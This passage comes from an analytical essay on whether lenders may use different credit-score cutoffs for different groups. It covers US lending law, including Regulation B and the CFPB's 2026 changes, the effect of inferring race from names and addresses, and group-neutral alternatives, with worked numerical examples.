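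Beth has a better defense based on Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring example. With a single cutoff, the lender treats her file exactly as it would treat Amy's, and the score may overstate her chances only because fewer people in her group repay. Raising her cutoff would then be like giving male job applicants extra points. But a lender could use the same reasoning to defend refusing a recent immigrant with a score of 0.80 and an 86% chance of repaying, by saying that it treats identical files identically.

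A reformer might want lenders to lower a disadvantaged group's cutoff when the score understates the group's chances of repaying, but not to raise it when the score overstates them. This rule needs a justification other than treating equal risks equally, which requires both corrections, or treating identical files identically, which rules out both.

Past injustice might provide a reason for the asymmetric rule. Lippert-Rasmussen mentions the possibility that poor calibration isn't unfair when it favors a group whose different base rate results from injustice, but does not endorse it, partly out of doubt that there is an independent duty not to compound injustice. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that fair procedures can hinder social justice. Someone who defends the asymmetric rule this way may have to present it as a way to make society more just, even though it makes the procedure somewhat less fair.

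Doubts about the records provide a narrower justification. A fairly small number of false defaults in their files would be enough to explain why Black borrowers seem to default on new accounts more often than predicted. A lender could reasonably demand stronger evidence before raising a disadvantaged group's cutoff than before lowering it, since raising it by mistake would add to the group's disadvantage. This justification would weaken as the records improved, and some errors may make a group look safer than it is.

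The strongest justification for different cutoffs is probably that refusal harms some groups more than others. This justification applies one rule to everyone and leads to different cutoffs only where the harms differ. But it depends on evidence about the harms of both refusal and default, which could favor a higher cutoff for group B if default does enough extra harm in that group.

A lender that adopts the asymmetric rule also has to justify its decision to people in group A who have the same 80% chance of repaying as Beth but don't get a loan. If it used a single cutoff, it could tell them that it would have refused Beth too with a file like theirs. It can't say this if it lowers the cutoff for some groups, because it no longer treats identical files identically. It would have to admit that it gives more weight to some applicants' interests and explain why.

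## Separate cutoffs under American lending law

American law settles most of this dispute for lenders when the groups are races or sexes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination against credit applicants because of sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the exercise of rights under consumer credit law. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has administered since 2011, contains the detailed rules.

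A lender that requires a score of 0.76 from applicants of one race and 0.82 from those of another is treating applicants differently because of race, which lawyers call disparate treatment. American lending law bans this even when using race or sex would improve predictions. Under the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a credit scoring system may use age as a variable but no other protected trait. Recalibrating the score by race or sex would break the same rule, since it has the same effect as separate cutoffs.

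The ban stops lenders from either lowering or raising a group's cutoff to correct the score. If the groups are races and the score understates group B's chances, the lender has to treat Amy and Beth alike even though Beth is the better risk. On the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, the ban hurts women, because the lender overestimates their risk and isn't allowed to correct for it. But the ban also stops lenders from raising the cutoff for Black applicants, which the Federal Reserve's data would support if accuracy were the only aim. It is less clear whether lenders can set a lower cutoff for recent immigrants. The act doesn't mention immigration, but a court might see such a cutoff as a stand-in for national origin.

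### Age

Lenders have more freedom with age. Regulation B (12 CFR 1002.6(b)) allows a scoring system to use age to predict repayment if the system is based on data, is statistically sound, and doesn't count age against elderly applicants (those 62 or older). The lender must keep checking the system against its own data, for example by comparing delinquency rates across score ranges. Loan officers who decide without such a system may consider age only to assess a specific element of creditworthiness, though they too may favor elderly applicants.

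If a score is 3 points too high for people under 30, the lender can build a 3-point deduction for them into the scoring system, which has the same effect as a higher cutoff. But the lender may not make the same correction for people over 62, even if their scores are also 3 points too high. Congress chose this asymmetric rule, and a reformer might want a similar one for disadvantaged groups.

Correcting a score that is too low for the young is harder. Regulation B bars a lender from giving elderly applicants a less favorable age factor than it gives the younger group it treats best. A lender that adds 3 points for people under 30 therefore has to add at least 3 for people over 62. If the older group's scores were already accurate, a lender that breaks even at an 82% chance of repayment would approve some older applicants with only a 79% chance.

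### Disparate impact and the 2026 rule

A single cutoff can also lead to a discrimination claim. Under the theory of disparate impact, a policy that treats everyone alike may be illegal if it hurts a protected group disproportionately. Regulation B recognized this theory from 1977, calling it the "effects test". A lender could defend its policy by showing that it met a legitimate business need, but the defense failed if another policy with a smaller disparity would have met the need about as well.

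The disparate impact doctrine gave lenders a reason to look for a different policy that applied to everyone and left a smaller gap between racial groups, but it didn't permit them to use separate cutoffs by race.

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removes the effects test from Regulation B and states that the act does not support the test. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. A neutral criterion can still be illegal if a lender uses it as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected trait.

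The CFPB argues that the Supreme Court has found disparate impact in other civil rights laws because they refer to the effects of actions, and that the credit act has no such language. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, as the employment law does, and that Congress had the leading employment case in mind. The committee reports from the 1970s support NCLC on what Congress intended, but the CFPB gives more weight to the text. Two federal appeals courts have, with little analysis, accepted disparate impact under the act, and two others have assumed that it applies without deciding. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

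The change matters least for mortgages. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, a separate law, allows disparate-impact claims. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on these claims, but NCLC expects them to survive even if it does. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, people would have to rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading.

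### Special purpose credit programs

The same rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which were the main legal way to apply a different standard to an underserved group. Congress exempted three kinds of program in 1976: those that a law expressly authorizes for economically disadvantaged people, those that nonprofits run for their members or for disadvantaged people, and those that for-profit lenders offer to meet "special social needs".

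For-profit lenders needed a written plan that identified whom the program would help. These had to be people who would probably be refused credit, or offered worse terms, under the lender's usual standards. The lender could then restrict the program to one race or sex. When the Federal Reserve Board wrote the original regulation, it gave the example of a program for impoverished American Indians. The lender could turn away everyone else, but it couldn't favor men over women among those who qualified.

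Under such a program, a lender could accept a score of 0.76 from group B while requiring 0.82 for its ordinary loans. The lender could do this to correct a score that underrated the group, or to pursue equal opportunity when the score did not underrate the group. It could not use the program to raise a group's cutoff.

Under the new rule, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a program. This also applies to programs in which a for-profit lender only participates, such as a nonprofit's program with a bank as a partner. Lenders may still use religion, marital status, age or public assistance income, but only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise be refused credit because of that trait. They can no longer justify a program on the grounds that borrowers would otherwise get worse terms. The old standards still apply to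 loans made before the rule took effect.

The new test excludes the problem that separate cutoffs address. If Beth's score understates her chance of repaying, the lender refuses her because of her score and not because of her group, even though her group membership predicts the error. The CFPB reasons that when something other than a protected trait keeps people from getting credit, a lender should base its program on that factor. This would work for Beth if her score were too low because of something the lender could observe, such as a short credit history, but not if group membership were the only known sign of the error.

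Critics also object that, to justify a program under the test, a lender would have to show that it would otherwise refuse people because of a protected trait, which would usually be illegal. The CFPB answers that lenders seeking an exception to the ban should have to explain why they need one. An industry group objected that the agency relied on legislative history to restrict these programs after dismissing similar history on disparate impact. The agency replied that Congress told it to set standards for the programs but left their purpose vague, so the history is a reasonable guide.

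The CFPB expects the restrictions to have limited effects because it believes few programs exist. *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026) reports that some lenders had already dropped theirs.

### Withdrawn guidance and lawsuits

Regulators also withdrew the advice that had encouraged these programs. In June 2026, the CFPB rescinded a 2020 advisory opinion on how to set one up (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026). The agency called the opinion "now outdated" (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). In August, seven federal agencies rescinded a 2022 statement that had encouraged lenders to offer the programs (Volkova, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, 2026).

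The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington, D.C., to overturn the rule. It argues that the changes conflict with the act, that the CFPB skipped required steps, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The Alliance didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

On October 29 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit, in federal court in Massachusetts. It challenges the changes on disparate impact and special purpose programs, and a third change that narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

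The CFPB wrote the rule so that if a court strikes down one part, the others can remain in effect. A court could therefore restore the programs without restoring disparate impact, or the reverse. If it struck down only the ban on using race and sex, the requirement for evidence about each borrower would apply to those traits too. Even if the plaintiffs won completely, lenders couldn't use separate cutoffs by race in their ordinary lending.

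### When lenders have to guess the group

Even a lender that only wants to test its score by race usually lacks the data. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race, and the 2026 rule left that ban in place. Mortgages are the main exception. Lenders may also collect this data to test themselves for discrimination, but they can't use it to judge applicants. Some small-business lenders will have to collect race in broad categories from January 1, 2028, according to the consultancy KPMG.

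Lenders and researchers therefore guess race from names and addresses. A common method starts with the racial mix of people who have a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose half the people with a surname belong to group A and half to group B, and a neighborhood is home to 1 in 10,000 members of group A and 3 in 10,000 members of group B. A resident with that surname is then three times as likely to belong to group B as to group A, which means a 75% chance of belonging to group B.

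Deciding on loans by guessed race would also be illegal, but an example shows how much wrong guesses would weaken a correction. Suppose groups A and B have equal numbers of people who would repay, and the lender guesses the group correctly for 80% of them in each group. With a single cutoff, it approves 80% of group A's repayers and 60% of group B's. When repayers are sorted by guessed group instead, the approval rates are 76% for A and 64% for B, so the 20-point gap appears to be 12 points.

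The lender then lowers the cutoff for people it guesses to be in group B until their rate also reaches 76%. If the lower cutoff raises their rate by 12 percentage points whichever group they really belong to, the true rates are as follows.

| People who would repay | Approved with a single cutoff | Approved after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, guessed correctly | 80% | 80% |
| Group A, guessed to be in B | 80% | 92% |
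| Group B, guessed correctly | 60% | 72% |
| Group B, guessed to be in A | 60% | 60% |
| All of group A | 80% | 82.4% |
| All of group B | 60% | 69.6% |

The lender's own figures show no gap, but the real gap is still 12.8 points. Wrong guesses do damage twice, first by hiding part of the gap and then by sending part of the correction to the wrong people. Let *u* be the share of group B among repayers guessed to be in B, minus its share among those guessed to be in A. Let *v* be the share of group B's repayers guessed to be in B, minus the same share for group A. The fraction of the original gap that remains is

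1 − *u* × *v*

In the example both differences are 0.6, so 64% of the gap remains. With guesses that are right 95% of the time, 19% would remain. More of the gap remains when a group is small, because most of the people guessed to belong to it may belong to the larger group. If group B had only a tenth of all repayers, guesses with 80% accuracy would leave about 83% of the gap.

Corrections for accuracy lose as much when the lender guesses each person's group. In the earlier example of a score that understates everyone in group B by 6 points, the best single cutoff costs the lender $900, and the right separate cutoffs cost nothing. If the lender guesses the group correctly 80% of the time, its best cutoffs are about 0.81 for people it places in group A and 0.77 for those it places in group B, and they still cost $576.

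These calculations assume that wrong guesses are unrelated to creditworthiness. But members of group B who live in mostly group A neighborhoods may have higher incomes and better scores than the rest of their group. Suppose the lender approves 80% of the repayers in group B whom it mistakes for members of A, and 55% of the others. In group A, it approves 70% of the repayers whom it mistakes for members of B, and 82.5% of the others. The overall approval rates for repayers are still 80% in A and 60% in B, but the gap between the guessed groups is now 24 points instead of the true 20. A test based on guesses can therefore exaggerate a gap as well as hide one. The CFPB declined requests to confirm in the rule that lenders may keep using such guesses to check their compliance.

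### Substitutes that ignore group membership

Lenders can try to narrow gaps between groups without considering an applicant's race or sex in their decisions. The methods for doing this differ in which problems they can fix.

| Method | What it can repair | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs by neighborhood income | Errors and unequal chances that follow neighborhood lines | Gaps between groups in the same neighborhood |
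| Weights from neutral samples | Inputs whose weights are wrong because they stand in for a group | Differences in repayment between groups with the same inputs |
| A search among equally accurate models | Gaps that come from arbitrary choices in building the model | Missing information and false records |

The CFPB confirms that lenders may target areas or income levels without setting up a special purpose program, as long as people of every race and sex can apply and the criteria aren't proxies for a protected trait. In the Philadelphia Fed's simulation, the lender achieved equal opportunity at little cost by lowering the cutoff in lower-income areas.

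How much a lower cutoff in lower-income areas narrows racial gaps depends on where each group lives. Suppose half of group B's applicants who would repay live in these areas, compared with a fifth of group A's, and the lower cutoff raises the approval rate for such applicants there by 10 percentage points. The overall approval rate for applicants who would repay then rises by 5 points in group B and 2 points in group A, so the gap narrows by only 3 points.

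Separate cutoffs are better suited to equal opportunity than to accuracy. The Federal Reserve found that residents of low-income neighborhoods defaulted more often than their scores predicted, so a lender that wanted only accuracy would raise the cutoff there. For mortgages, that would look a lot like redlining and could lead to a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act.

**Weights from neutral samples.** A developer can estimate a model's weights so that differences between groups don't distort them, then apply one formula to everyone. Suppose that, within each group, having a finance-company loan lowers the chance of repaying by 3 points. Suppose also that group B repays 10 points less often than group A among people with the same inputs, and makes up 60% of those with such loans but 30% of everyone else. A model that ignores group membership will give these loans a penalty of

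3 + 10 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 6 points

Half of that penalty exists only because the loans help to identify group B. Neutral estimation reduces the penalty to 3 points, which can improve the ranking within both groups. It doesn't remove the 10-point difference in repayment, and it had little effect when the Federal Reserve Board tried it on real credit files. The method also requires knowing each borrower's group in the development sample, which most lenders outside the mortgage market would have to guess.

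Models can be about equally accurate overall and still rank individuals differently. One might rely heavily on the length of credit history and another on recent payments, and recent immigrants would probably do better under the second. A lender could choose whichever of these models has the smallest gap between groups, as Coston and colleagues did with simulated outcomes for Australian loan applicants. Unlike a separate cutoff, a new model can also correct some wrong rankings within a group.

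A lender that tests many models can also find improvements that aren't real. Suppose it tests 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measured gap has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest measured gap will be only about 5 points. The lender should therefore measure the chosen model's gap again on new data.

The effects test used to give lenders a reason to do this kind of search for every type of credit. The Fair Housing Act still does for mortgages, and some state laws do for other loans. NCLC notes that New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. But a lender that picks a model because it helps a particular race could face a claim of intentional discrimination. The CFPB declined to specify how far lenders may go in considering how their policies affect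 different groups.
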